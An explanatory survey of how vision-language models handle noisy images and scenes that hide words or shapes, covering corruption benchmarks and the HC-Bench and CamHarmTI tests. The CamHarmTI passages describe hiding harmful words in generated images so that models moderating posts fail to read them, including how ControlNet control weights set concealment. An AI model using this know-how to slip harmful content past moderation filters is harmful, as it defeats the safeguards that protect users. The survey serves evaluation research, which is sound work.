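# How vision-language models of different sizes handle noisy images and images with hidden content

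## How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model is a program that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to read documents, answer questions about photographs and screen pictures that users post online. Current models read ordinary print in a photograph well, but they often fail to read a word formed by the scenery itself, which most people can still read.

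*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a picture of a family gathering on a beach, in which the bodies, hair, clothing and picnic mats together spell the word "die". People read the word easily, but models name the people, hair, clothes and mats and miss the word. In *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), o4-mini, an OpenAI model of that year, missed the words "New York" in a picture even when the prompt supplied the answer. Newer models have the same problem. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows pictures containing strings that a person can read, to which GPT, Gemini and Claude models each answered "No text in this image". The tests included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

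Pictures like these raise three questions: how far does accuracy fall, does a larger model do better, and why does the model fail at all when the word is large and in the pixels? The answers depend on what happens to an image before the model writes its first word.

### From pixels to patches

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The model first resizes the grid, and model families differ in how they do it. Qwen2.5-VL, an open family from Alibaba, keeps an image close to its original size and adjusts each side to a multiple of 28 pixels (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 works at 896 by 896 pixels and the InternVL3.5 family at 448 by 448 (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). InternVL models cover a larger image with more tiles of that size,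 so their input grows by whole tiles. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) contrasts this with the Qwen models, whose input grows in small steps.

Next, the model cuts the resized image into square patches. In Qwen2.5-VL, each patch is 14 pixels on a side with three color values per pixel, which makes 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A patch is the smallest piece of the image that gets its own representation.

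Qwen2.5-VL divides an image into patches 14 pixels square, after resizing it so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. An image of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes 1008 by 1008, which gives 72 patches a side and 5,184 in all. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IlluChar, a test set of 1000 by 1000 images with hidden characters, and counts a character as large if it measures 600 pixels or more. An upright stroke that runs the full height of a 600-pixel letter is about 43 patches long. If the stroke is 60 pixels thick, it is just over four patches wide and covers roughly 180 patches.

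None of those 180 patches contains a letter. In the beach picture, one might contain some hair and another a corner of a mat. The large hidden letter exists only in the relation between distant patches, so a later part of the model has to put it together. In ordinary print, a letter 14 or 20 pixels tall on a scanned page fits into one or two patches with all its strokes.

### The encoder, the connector and the language model

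The model's vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, or rows of numbers. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder gives every patch a vector of 1,280 numbers and revises all the vectors in 32 successive layers.

Patches exchange information through an operation called attention. For each patch, the encoder scores how relevant every other patch is to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the patches' information. The patch's new vector then includes some information from the heavily weighted patches.

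Attention over a whole image of 5,184 patches would require about 27 million pairwise scores in each layer. To reduce this computation, the Qwen Team limited attention in 28 of the 32 layers to windows of at most 8 by 8 patches, or 112 pixels a side. A stroke 600 pixels long passes through at least six such windows, so within the encoder, information can pass between its top and bottom only in the four layers that cover the full image. The design alone does not establish whether this limit causes any of the failures.

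The connector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model accepts. Qwen2.5-VL's connector joins four neighbouring patch vectors into one row of 5,120 numbers and passes it through a small two-layer network, which outputs a single vector, 3,584 numbers long in the 7-billion-parameter model. Our 5,184 patches therefore become 1,296 vectors. The successor family, Qwen3-VL, uses patches of 16 pixels and also merges them in fours, according to *VTCBench* (2025), so the same image yields about 62 patches a side and 31 × 31 = 961 vectors. Tu and colleagues found that each additional image added 963 items to the model's input, which matches 961 vectors plus, presumably, two markers for the start and end of the image.

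Finally, the language model processes the image vectors together with the question. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector, and the image vectors join the same sequence, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for Qwen2.5-VL. The language model then applies attention to both image and text and produces the answer one token at a time. In Qwen3-VL, the connector also takes vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them in the first three layers of the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) presents this as a way to preserve both low-level and high-level visual information.

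### Fine stripes and broad shapes

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. Fine textures have a high spatial frequency and broad shapes have a low one, and the same picture can contain both.

Suppose vertical stripes fill our 1000-pixel image. Over most of it, black and white stripes alternate, each two pixels wide. Inside the outline of a 600-pixel letter, the black stripes are three pixels wide and the white ones are one pixel wide. The stripes repeat every four pixels, or 250 times across the image, which is a high frequency. The letter changes the local average brightness only at the edges of its strokes, a handful of times across the image, which is a low frequency. A 14-pixel patch holds three and a half repeats of the stripes and, in most places, no edge of the letter.

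As a viewer steps back from the picture, everything in it shrinks in proportion on the retina. The stripes soon become too fine for the eye to separate, and black and white average out to grey. Half the area outside the letter is black, compared with three quarters of the area inside it, so the viewer sees a dark grey letter on a lighter grey background. The letter stays visible because it is 150 times as tall as one repeat of the stripes. Squinting blurs the image and has much the same effect. A computer can imitate both by blurring or shrinking an image, since either operation averages neighbouring pixels and removes the highest frequencies first.

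The trick works only if the average brightness inside the letter differs from the average outside it. If the black and white stripes had both been wider by the same factor inside the letter, a strong enough blur would have turned the letter and its background the same grey, and stepping back far enough would have hidden the letter instead of revealing it.

People do not always manage this at a glance, either. Tu and colleagues let ten participants study the IlluChar images for as long as they liked. All ten squinted and moved away from the picture unprompted, and they got nearly everything right. When they saw each image for only one second, their accuracy dropped to 60%. So people do better than the models partly because they can change their view of the image, which a model given one fixed image cannot do by itself.

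### Parameters and model sizes

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and they determine how each layer transforms its input. Developers usually offer a model in several sizes, because a bigger model tends to answer better but costs more to run. The name of each version gives its approximate parameter count. Qwen2.5-VL comes in versions with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 72B), and Gemma 3's sizes include 4B, 12B and 27B. Qwen3-VL has six sizes from 2B to 235B. Two of the six are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. The largest, 235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

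In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) point out that most model families enlarge the language model and reuse nearly the same vision encoder. According to the Qwen2.5-VL report, the encoder has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers in all three sizes, while the language model's vectors grow from 2,048 numbers in the 3B model to 8,192 in the 72B model. The encoders share a design but are not identical, because training continues with encoder and language model together. Qwen3-VL uses an encoder of 300 million parameters in its 2B and 4B models and one of 400 million in the rest. The larger encoder makes up about 5% of the 8B model and less than 0.2% of the 235B model.

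In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from four families. They caution that models of different sizes in the same family may differ in vision encoder and training data as well as in language model. In the Qwen and Gemma families, though, comparing a small model with a large one mainly compares their language models.

### Four kinds of altered image

Researchers have altered images in many ways to test these models, and their names for the altered images overlap badly. Four kinds of altered image cover nearly all of the tests.

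Overlaid noise is random or mechanical damage, such as grain, blur, or the blocky marks of heavy compression, that leaves an image's content in plain view. Anvekar and colleagues applied 15 pixel-level changes of this sort to photographs of celebrities and images of single words, and the face or word remained the most conspicuous thing in each image.

A noise background fills the image with texture instead of a scene. A character is visible only because the texture differs slightly inside its outline, as in the striped letter above. Tu and colleagues used five textures, which were vertical stripes of differing width, random grain with a different base grey inside the character, a field of dots that change in size, a maze-like pattern, and a scatter of tiny symbols with one set inside the character and another outside.

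In semantic camouflage, the parts of a coherent scene together form a hidden word or shape, as in the beach picture. Researchers usually make such pictures with an image generator that follows a black-and-white stencil of the word, and their papers use the terms "illusions" or "hidden content".

A stylised illusion redraws a recognisable image in another style or scene while keeping its spatial layout. Anvekar and colleagues made 15 of these for each face and word. One of their tasks tests whether a model still recognises the original after its appearance has changed. The model is given the original and must pick the altered picture of the same person or word from four candidates. Stylised illusions are easy to confuse with camouflaged scenes because papers call both "illusions" and the same software often generates both.

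A few test images fit none of these descriptions neatly. Li, Zhou and colleagues also darkened ordinary scenes by up to 50% inside the outline of a word. The scene is still coherent, but the letters come from the change in brightness, not from people and objects.

Classical illusions of size and length differ from images with hidden content because the human impression is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, and a ruler corrects the mistake, whereas the word on the beach really is in the picture. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each recognised the Müller-Lyer figure by name in all 20 trials, so a model could give the textbook answer from memory. A newly generated scene with a word in it has no textbook answer to recall. In *Classical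 visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew new versions of 25 classical illusions and, as a control, removed the elements that produce the effect. For five of the figures, models gave the illusion answer to the control as well.

Adversarial perturbations also differ in that an attacker computes them against a particular model, typically by working out which small change to each pixel value would most increase that model's error. The attacker keeps every change too small for a person to notice, but the model's answer changes. Hiding words requires no access to a model, and people can see the alteration. Li, Zhou and colleagues came closer to targeting software, because they scored candidate pictures partly by comparing how often a text-recognition program detected text at full size and in a shrunken copy. This scoring favours well-concealed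 words, but it does not tune the pixels against any of the 12 models they later tested.

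## Images with noise laid over them

Most vision-language models still perform well on images with ordinary damage. In a large benchmark from March 2026, strong JPEG compression lowered the scores of two families of open models by less than one percentage point on average, and strong camera-like grain lowered the scores of four families by 5 to 13 points. A few alterations, most of which distort or resample the picture, lowered scores by up to 34 points.

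### What noise does to a pixel

Experimenters overlay noise on an image either by adding a random number to each pixel value or by applying a fixed operation, such as blurring or compression, to the whole image at a chosen strength.

Gaussian noise is the standard example of the random form, and *RECAP* (2026) gives an exact recipe for it. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. For each value, a program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1:

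altered value = clip(x + e), with e drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here x is the original value, and σ, the standard deviation of the bell curve, sets the strength.

A mid-grey pixel has the value 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At σ = 0.02, one standard deviation is about 5 steps, so roughly two thirds of such pixels end up between 123 and 133. At σ = 0.10, it is about 25 steps, and roughly two thirds end up between 103 and 153. A random draw 1.4 standard deviations above zero turns 128 into 135 with the weak noise and 164 with the strong noise. Red, green and blue each get their own draw, so a grey surface breaks up into coloured grain.

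Noise largely cancels out when averaged over an area. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels has 196 values per colour, each with independent noise, so the patch's average noise varies only a fourteenth as much as the noise in a single value. At σ = 0.10, a typical pixel shifts by about 25 steps, but the average brightness of the patch shifts by only about 2. As noise increases, it therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes.

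Blur removes fine detail without adding anything. JPEG compression approximates the image in small blocks, which become visible at low quality settings. *RECAP* describes the damage as nearly imperceptible at quality 70 and pronounced at quality 10.

### Severity levels and ImageNet-C

Current benchmarks grade damage in levels, following ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 alterations, at five levels each, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The alterations imitate damage that occurs in real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, a moving camera causes motion blur, and frost forms on lenses and windows. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average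 performance under such everyday damage, rather than the worst case an attacker could construct.

Their main score, the mean corruption error, adds up a model's error rates over the five levels of an alteration, divides the sum by the corresponding sum for an older network called AlexNet, and averages the result over all 15 alterations. A model that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually get a better score even if the alterations raise its error rate just as much, so they also computed a second score that subtracts the clean error first. Clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, but the newer networks were hardly more robust by the second score.

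Severity levels are program settings, so the same level can mean different amounts of damage in different benchmarks. *DistortBench* (2026) defines severity by the parameters used to produce each image, and its five levels of blur range from barely perceptible to clearly visible. The top level of ImageNet-C is much harsher, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves it out because the damage often hides the object. In *SwordBench*, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, visibly lost accuracy to Gaussian noise from level 3.

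*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) applies blur, noise, compression and shrinking together and raises all four until the model no longer recognises the subject, so the final levels depend on the image instead of being fixed. The noise starts at a standard deviation of 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, about the same as the stronger noise on the grey pixel above.

### Which alterations do most harm

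*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It alters each image in 49 ways. Of these alterations, 42 have low, middle and high settings and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 versions of every image. The main comparison covers nine open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, each with 4 to 30 billion total parameters. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question.

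The models also answered every question without the image. Their accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is a much better test of how image damage affects perception. With clean images, accuracy on MMBench ranged from 85.3% to 90.7%.

The accuracy drops below are percentage points on MMBench, averaged over three model sizes in each family.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL: low | middle | high | InternVL3.5: low | middle | high |
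|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Solarising (inverts bright areas) | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
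| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Gaussian noise at the low setting (σ = 0.02) did not lower scores on MMBench. Turning the image upside down lowered them by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Both drops were larger than those from most of the alterations at their high setting.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models handle meaning well but are fragile when the spatial structure of an image changes. They suggest that bending or rearranging pixels disturbs the contents of each patch, while grain and compression leave the local layout intact. The elastic distortion results fit this explanation best, because all nine models lost between 23 and 29 points at the high setting. However, no experiment in the study isolates the patches as the cause, and gentle distortion had almost no effect.

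The upsampling result is harder to interpret. The program enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, but the listed settings don't specify whether it then crops it. Enlargement alone should barely matter to Gemma 3, which works at 896 by 896 pixels and would shrink the picture back. Yet Gemma 3 lost 32.1 points at the high setting. The program may have cropped the picture, in which case the models failed because most of it was missing. If so, the largest drop in the benchmark is a poor measure of how well models see.

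Mirroring images left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points, though some of that drop may come from the scoring rather than from model errors. The questions and answer key stayed the same, so a model that correctly reports an object on the left of a mirrored image is marked wrong.

Saxena and colleagues also computed the mean corruption error, using Gemma 3 12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best score on MMBench, at 62.9% of Gemma's error. On clean images, its error rate was already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so practically all of its advantage on damaged images was already present on clean ones.

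### Whether a worse-looking image costs more

Saxena and colleagues report that visible severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. This holds for comparisons between different alterations, but within one alteration, a stronger setting usually lowered scores more, at least on MMBench. Nine models and 42 graded alterations give 378 combinations. At the low setting, 304 of them lost no more than one point, compared with only 94 at the high setting. The number that lost over ten points rose from 2 to 38. The rank correlation between setting and loss averaged 0.71, where 1 would mean that the loss always grew with the setting.

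On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, but much of the disorder could be due to chance. At the low setting, damage turned 2.16% of answers from right to wrong and 1.74% from wrong to right, or about 11 and 9 questions out of 532. Differences this small can easily put the three settings in the wrong order. The benchmark uses the same random noise for every model, which makes the results repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still give a different order.

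These reversals also mean that a model's score can stay the same even when noise makes some of its answers wrong. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy can appear to improve even when a model loses answers it got right on clean images.

Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, reversed the usual order by doing more harm at its low setting than at its high setting in both model families in the table. Programs for this effect normally swap nearby pixels and smooth the image. The benchmark lists only the amount of smoothing as changing between settings, so the high setting may be milder for the model because the extra smoothing partly removes the damage done by the swapping.

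Comparisons across alterations are less reliable, since "low" glass blur and "high" compression don't share a common scale. Low glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average and high JPEG compression by well under one in the two families above, but the high setting was quality 20, and *RECAP* goes down to 10. *VLM-RobustBench* has no human participants either, so it cannot show which altered images people would also have found difficult.

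### Noise strong enough to cancel the image

The nine models above are fairly small, and none is a leading model of autumn 2026. More recently, in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an existing vision encoder to GLM-5.3, a 2026 language model without built-in vision, and trained only the small connector. The combined model scored 62.89% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.85% without them.

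Moderate noise and moderate changes in brightness or saturation did not clearly lower overall scores. Lee and colleagues tried severe settings on 180 questions to find levels that did, then confirmed them on the other 1,550. Noise at σ = 1.0 lowered scores by 21.42 points, and making the image twelve times brighter lowered them by 17.48.

If σ is on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, noise of 1.0 turns about 62% of the colour values on a mid-grey surface fully dark or fully bright. The noise lowered accuracy by 21.42 points, almost exactly the 21.04 points that the images had added. The model kept about two thirds of its clean accuracy but did no better than it would have without an image, so retention figures should be reported alongside a no-image score. This model is also unusual because its encoder and language model were never trained together, and the result may not apply to more typical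 models.

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) also found that high accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness when they blurred, faded, cropped and rotated the images in chemistry and mathematics questions. The paper's main index averages relative accuracy loss with up to three other quantities, including the change in how varied a model's answers are, so its values do not show how many points of accuracy a model lost. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a weak correlation between clean accuracy and robustness in MMRobustBench, which covers 14 alterations across seven sets of questions.

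### What a caption score can show

Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, had models describe noisy images instead of answering questions about them. They tested BLIP, BLIP-2, SmolVLM, SmolVLM2, PaliGemma, PaliGemma 2 and two versions of LLaVA. Their clean images came from NoCaps and 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, which both have human-written captions. The distortions they applied to the Flickr images included Gaussian and impulse noise, several kinds of blur, snow and compression. The Gaussian noise ranged from σ = 0.1, which they call mild, to 1.0. On a common scale, their mild noise is as strong as the high setting in *VLM-RobustBench*.

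They scored the captions in two ways. Measures such as BLEU and CIDEr count the words and phrases that a model's caption shares with the human ones, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare, informative phrases. The other score uses Sentence-BERT to turn each caption into a vector, then takes the cosine of the angle between two captions' vectors. Captions with similar meanings get a cosine near 1, even if they share few words.

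In their captioning study, Velayuthan and Tavakkoli report that JPEG compression and motion blur did the most harm, with a similarity of 0.228 under strong compression. This conflicts with *VLM-RobustBench*, which found only tiny losses from JPEG compression. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli used older models and do not state their JPEG quality settings, so the two tests may have used very different amounts of compression.

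Its published figures do not support the ranking well either. The table of noisy results has no row for JPEG, and the score is higher under strong motion blur (0.362) than under strong defocus blur (0.239). Each row comes from one model, and the model changes from row to row. SmolVLM scored 0.431 under weak Gaussian noise and BLIP-2 scored 0.471 under strong Gaussian noise, but this does not mean that more noise helps, because the models are different. The *VLM-RobustBench* result on JPEG is more reliable because the same models answered the same questions at every setting, though it only covers JPEG quality down to 20.

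Caption similarity is also an indirect measure of what a model perceives. Even on clean Flickr images, the best model scored only 0.673, because two correct captions of the same photograph can mention different things. PaliGemma 2 scored 0.525 on those images and 0.632 on pixelated ones. The higher score probably reflects a change in how the model phrased its captions or an error in the figures, since pixelation is very unlikely to have helped it see the scene.

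Captions can also stay fluent while objects disappear from them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows captions that LLaVA, fitted with an attack-resistant vision encoder, produced at increasing levels of glass blur. At the first level, the model described a table with a vase of flowers. At the second, the caption no longer mentioned the flowers. At the third, the model described a room with a window, and at the fourth, a window with a view of trees. Each caption is plausible, and a similarity score gives partial credit for a shared setting or a similar sentence.

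When the prompt is unchanged, a large fall in one model's similarity score is decent evidence that the model no longer recognizes the main subject. The score cannot show whether the model detected a particular object or read a particular word, because a caption may leave out things the model detected. A direct question about the object is a better test, provided the model cannot guess the answer without the image.

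### Why these results do not carry over to hidden patterns

In a noisy photograph of a dog, the dog is still the most prominent object and is also the correct answer. Most patches still show a recognisable piece of fur, ear or leg under the noise, and the model succeeds by ignoring the noise.

The beach picture with the hidden word is undamaged, but what it most obviously shows, a family on a beach, is the wrong answer to a question about the word. The model has to notice an arrangement that normally wouldn't matter. When a letter appears only as a slight change in a noisy background, a tendency to ignore noise might even make the task harder.

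Training may widen the difference. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that these models are robust to many common kinds of damage because such images appear often in their training data. Blurred and compressed photographs are common online, but scenes arranged to spell a word are rare. Background knowledge also helps less with hidden content. GLM-5.3 answered over 40% of the MMMU-Pro questions with no image, but a beach scene gives no clue to the word hidden in it.

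Blurring a photograph removes detail that the model needs, and benchmarks count it as damage, but blurring the striped picture from the previous section makes the hidden letter easier to see.

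## Images whose scene hides a word or a shape

In 2025, vision-language models almost never named a word or object hidden by semantic camouflage, the technique behind the beach picture. On HC-Bench, a test set from that year, eleven models named between 0 and 5.36% of the hidden items when asked directly. On CamHarmTI, from December 2025, the best of twelve models read 2.1% of the words formed by a scene, while people read 95.75%. By comparison, strong camera-like grain lowered models' scores by 5 to 13 points.

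### How a generator fits a scene to a mask

Researchers make most camouflaged scenes with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture emerges. A text description, such as "a mountain lake", guides this process.

ControlNet is an add-on network that steers the generator with an image as well. For hidden content, that image is a mask, a black-and-white stencil of the word or shape. At each step, ControlNet computes a correction from the mask and adds it to the generator's internal values:

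steered values = original values + w × correction

The number w is the control weight. At w = 0 the mask has no influence, and the generator works from the description alone. As w grows, the light and dark areas of the picture follow the mask more closely.

Suppose the mask is a white letter on black and the description is of a mountain village. The generator can match both by placing snow and sunlit walls inside the letter and trees and shadow outside it. The mask fixes only broad areas of light and dark, so the generator can fill them with windows, branches and other fine detail. The letter is therefore mostly in the image's low spatial frequencies, while most of the high frequencies come from the scene.

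The control weight largely determines how hard the hidden content is to see. For HC-Bench, Li, Cai and Wang used weights of 1.2 to 1.4. Below 1.2, people could not perceive the hidden content, and above 1.4, the pictures had unnatural artefacts. Every image in the benchmark is therefore close to the limit of what people can perceive. A much higher weight might have produced letters that the models read easily, but in a scene that looked clearly unnatural.

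### Asking what is hidden

HC-Bench has 112 images, 56 with hidden text and 56 with hidden objects. Half of the texts are words in Latin letters, and the rest use Chinese characters and other scripts. The objects fall into seven classes, including faces, animals and vehicles, with eight images each. In both sets, half the items are common (the word "dog", a bed) and half are fairly rare (the word "saccharine", Cologne Cathedral). A language model wrote the scene descriptions, which are unrelated to the hidden items, so the scene gives no clue to the answer.

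For hidden objects, the direct question prompted the models to look beyond the obvious scene by asking what was in the image and whether there was "any other content hidden within this image". Human evaluators checked the answers. A text answer had to match the hidden word exactly, but an object answer only had to name the general category, so "face" was correct regardless of whose face was hidden.

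With 56 images of each kind, one image is worth 1.79 points. The top score of 5.36% belongs to Grok 3, which named three of the 56 objects and none of the texts. Qwen2-VL-7B found two objects and one text, and Qwen2-VL-72B found one of each. The other eight models found nothing at all:

- o4-mini
- Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- Mistral
- LLaVA-1.5-7B
- Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro
- Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking
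- DeepSeek-VL2

Altogether, the eleven models gave eight correct answers in 1,232 attempts.

Those eight answers are too few to rank the models. A model that finds 5% of such items in the long run would still score zero on a set of 56 about one time in eighteen. The scores do show that all eleven models were very bad at the task, and strict marking is not the reason. Exact matching could have caused a nearly correct reading of a word to be marked wrong, but scores were almost as low for objects, which were marked more leniently.

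The paper's abstract states that the range of 0 to 5.36% holds "even with explicit prompting", which is slightly off because Mistral reached 10.71% on objects when the question named the hidden object.

HC-Bench has a more serious gap because Li, Cai and Wang report no human accuracy. They chose the control weights so that people could see the hidden content, but they do not report how many of the 112 items people find or how quickly. The benchmark alone therefore does not show how far models fall behind people. The same models scored 91 to 100% after the researchers shrank the images, which shows that the content is in the pixels and that the models can recognize the words and objects.

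A July 2026 retest in *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) produced a higher HC-Bench score from a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, using the original prompts and scoring rules. The model identified 16 objects (28.6%) and 5.4% of the texts, or 17.0% overall. Two larger related models had identified two objects and one object, respectively.

It would be surprising if the 2B model really recognized so much more. In the original protocol, a model that fails a direct question gets a hint that names the answer, and Chen and Soydaner give a single score for the whole protocol. The model may therefore have been credited with some of the 16 objects for answering "yes" to a leading question. HC-Bench has no images without hidden content, so a model that said "yes" to every hint would score very well. Differences in how the two teams matched answers could also have affected the scores. The near-zero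 scores of 2025 are best read as very low under the marking used, since a related model's score differed by more than ten points when another team ran the same test.

### Letters made of objects and letters made by the whole scene

Unlike HC-Bench, CamHarmTI includes a human test and shows the same kind of word in several forms. Li, Zhou and colleagues built it to test whether models could moderate social media posts with harmful words hidden in the image. It has over 4,500 posts, with more than 1,500 for each of three ways of forming the word.

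Each post shows a sentence at the top or bottom of a picture, with one word left out and hidden in the middle of the picture. The sentence is harmful only when the hidden word is included, so a model that misses the word has little basis for flagging the post.

In compositional text, the elements of the scene suggest the word only when taken together, as in the beach scene. In object-formed text, objects such as shells or leaves form the letters. In the third form, the scene is darker inside the letters. As a control, the researchers printed the same text in black on white.

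The table gives the percentage of words that people and six of the twelve models read correctly in each form.

| Reader | Plain print | Letters made of objects | Letters made by the scene | Letters made by darkening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 97.0 | 95.75 | 98.25 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 90.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.4 | 87.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 |
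| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7 | 84.4 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100.0 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.3 | 54.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The abstract attributes the 2.1% to GPT-4o, but the paper's results table gives GPT-4o 0.3% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 2.1%, the highest score of the twelve. LLaVA's lead is tiny, since its published percentages fit a test set of 194 posts of each form, where 2.1% would be four pictures.

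The sets are this small because Li, Zhou and colleagues filtered the posts separately for each model. They kept a post only if the model, shown the text without the picture, judged the complete sentence harmful and the incomplete one harmless. This stops a model's moderation tendencies from distorting the results, but any two models may have been tested on different posts, so gaps of a point or two between them are not meaningful. The gap between the object column and the scene column is far too large for the filter to explain.

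Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 70.4% of words made of objects but 0.5% of words made by the scene, with the same prompt and the same kind of sentence. So the model can recognise letters in unusual materials and report a word that nobody typed, but it cannot find a letter when nothing marks it off from its surroundings. Object-formed text doesn't count as semantic camouflage because it has visible edges, like a row of shells on sand, and the word is the most conspicuous thing in the picture.

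No objects form the darkened letters, and the scene underneath is the same inside and outside each letter, yet the models in the table read fewer than 9% of them. The darkening is strongest at the centre of each stroke and fades toward the edges, so these letters have no sharp outline either. The lack of an outline may therefore matter more than the meaning of the people and objects that make up a hidden word.

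This comparison is not a controlled experiment. Pictures with words formed by objects probably also differ from the others in contrast, clutter and letter shape. The paper's main text and appendix name different image generators for these pictures. Separating these influences would require changing one property at a time while keeping the same letters.

People and models also received different instructions. For the reading test, four participants each looked at 300 posts, 100 of each form, and knew they were searching for hidden words. The models received a moderation prompt that said the image contained text and asked for the exact wording, so a model could copy only the visible part of the sentence. The difference in instructions probably lowered the models' scores, but it can't account for most of the gap, because the same prompt worked for object-formed words, and on HC-Bench a direct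 question about hidden content hardly helped.

In a second human study, closer to ordinary social media use, 114 people judged whether six posts were harmful without knowing that the pictures might hide anything. For words made by the scene, 71.43% of the answers were right on phones and 64.39% on desktop computers. So people miss many of these words when they have no reason to search for them. Phone users did better with all three forms, and Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that display size and pixel density play a part. A small screen shrinks the picture much as stepping back does. However, only 17 participants used a desktop computer. All six posts also came from a benchmark of harmful posts, so anyone who flagged every post would have scored 100%.

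The models' own harmfulness scores have the same weakness. LLaVA-1.5-13B flagged 38.9% of the posts with words formed by the scene as harmful but read the word in only 0.4% of them, so nearly all of those flags must have had some other cause. Testing whether a model found a hidden word therefore requires asking it for the word.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer releases still failed in the same general way in the 2026 tests by Peng and colleagues.

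### Choosing from a short list

A hidden item is easier to find when the viewer knows the possible answers. Illusory VQA, a 2025 benchmark, has three sets of pictures with items hidden in natural-looking scenes, one each for digits, items of clothing and animals. Each set has ten possible answers, so guessing alone would score 10%.

Chen and Soydaner report that people scored 96.69% on digits, 93.03% on animals and 74.60% on clothing. The clothing score is probably low because a coat, a shirt and a pullover have similar outlines, so it reflects the choice of the ten categories as much as the difficulty of seeing hidden shapes. These results show that people do not score near 100% on every test of this type.

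Chen and Soydaner compare these figures with those of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on such pictures, CLIP scored 91.80% on digits, 83.90% on clothing and 94.36% on animals. Their own system makes seven versions of each picture, for example with stronger contrast, traced edges or heavy blur. It makes the same versions of a stored template for each possible answer and picks the best match. It scored 96.0%, 85.5% and 97.6% on the same three sets. They write that this exceeds human performance on all three, but the digit score is slightly below the human 96.69%.

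Both systems were trained on hidden content, and both chose from only ten candidates instead of writing their own answer as a vision-language model can. A vague outline with two round parts is enough to pick "8" from ten digits, but it would hardly help a model that has to choose among all possible words. The results show that software can recover the hidden shapes, but not that a general-purpose model would find them unprompted.

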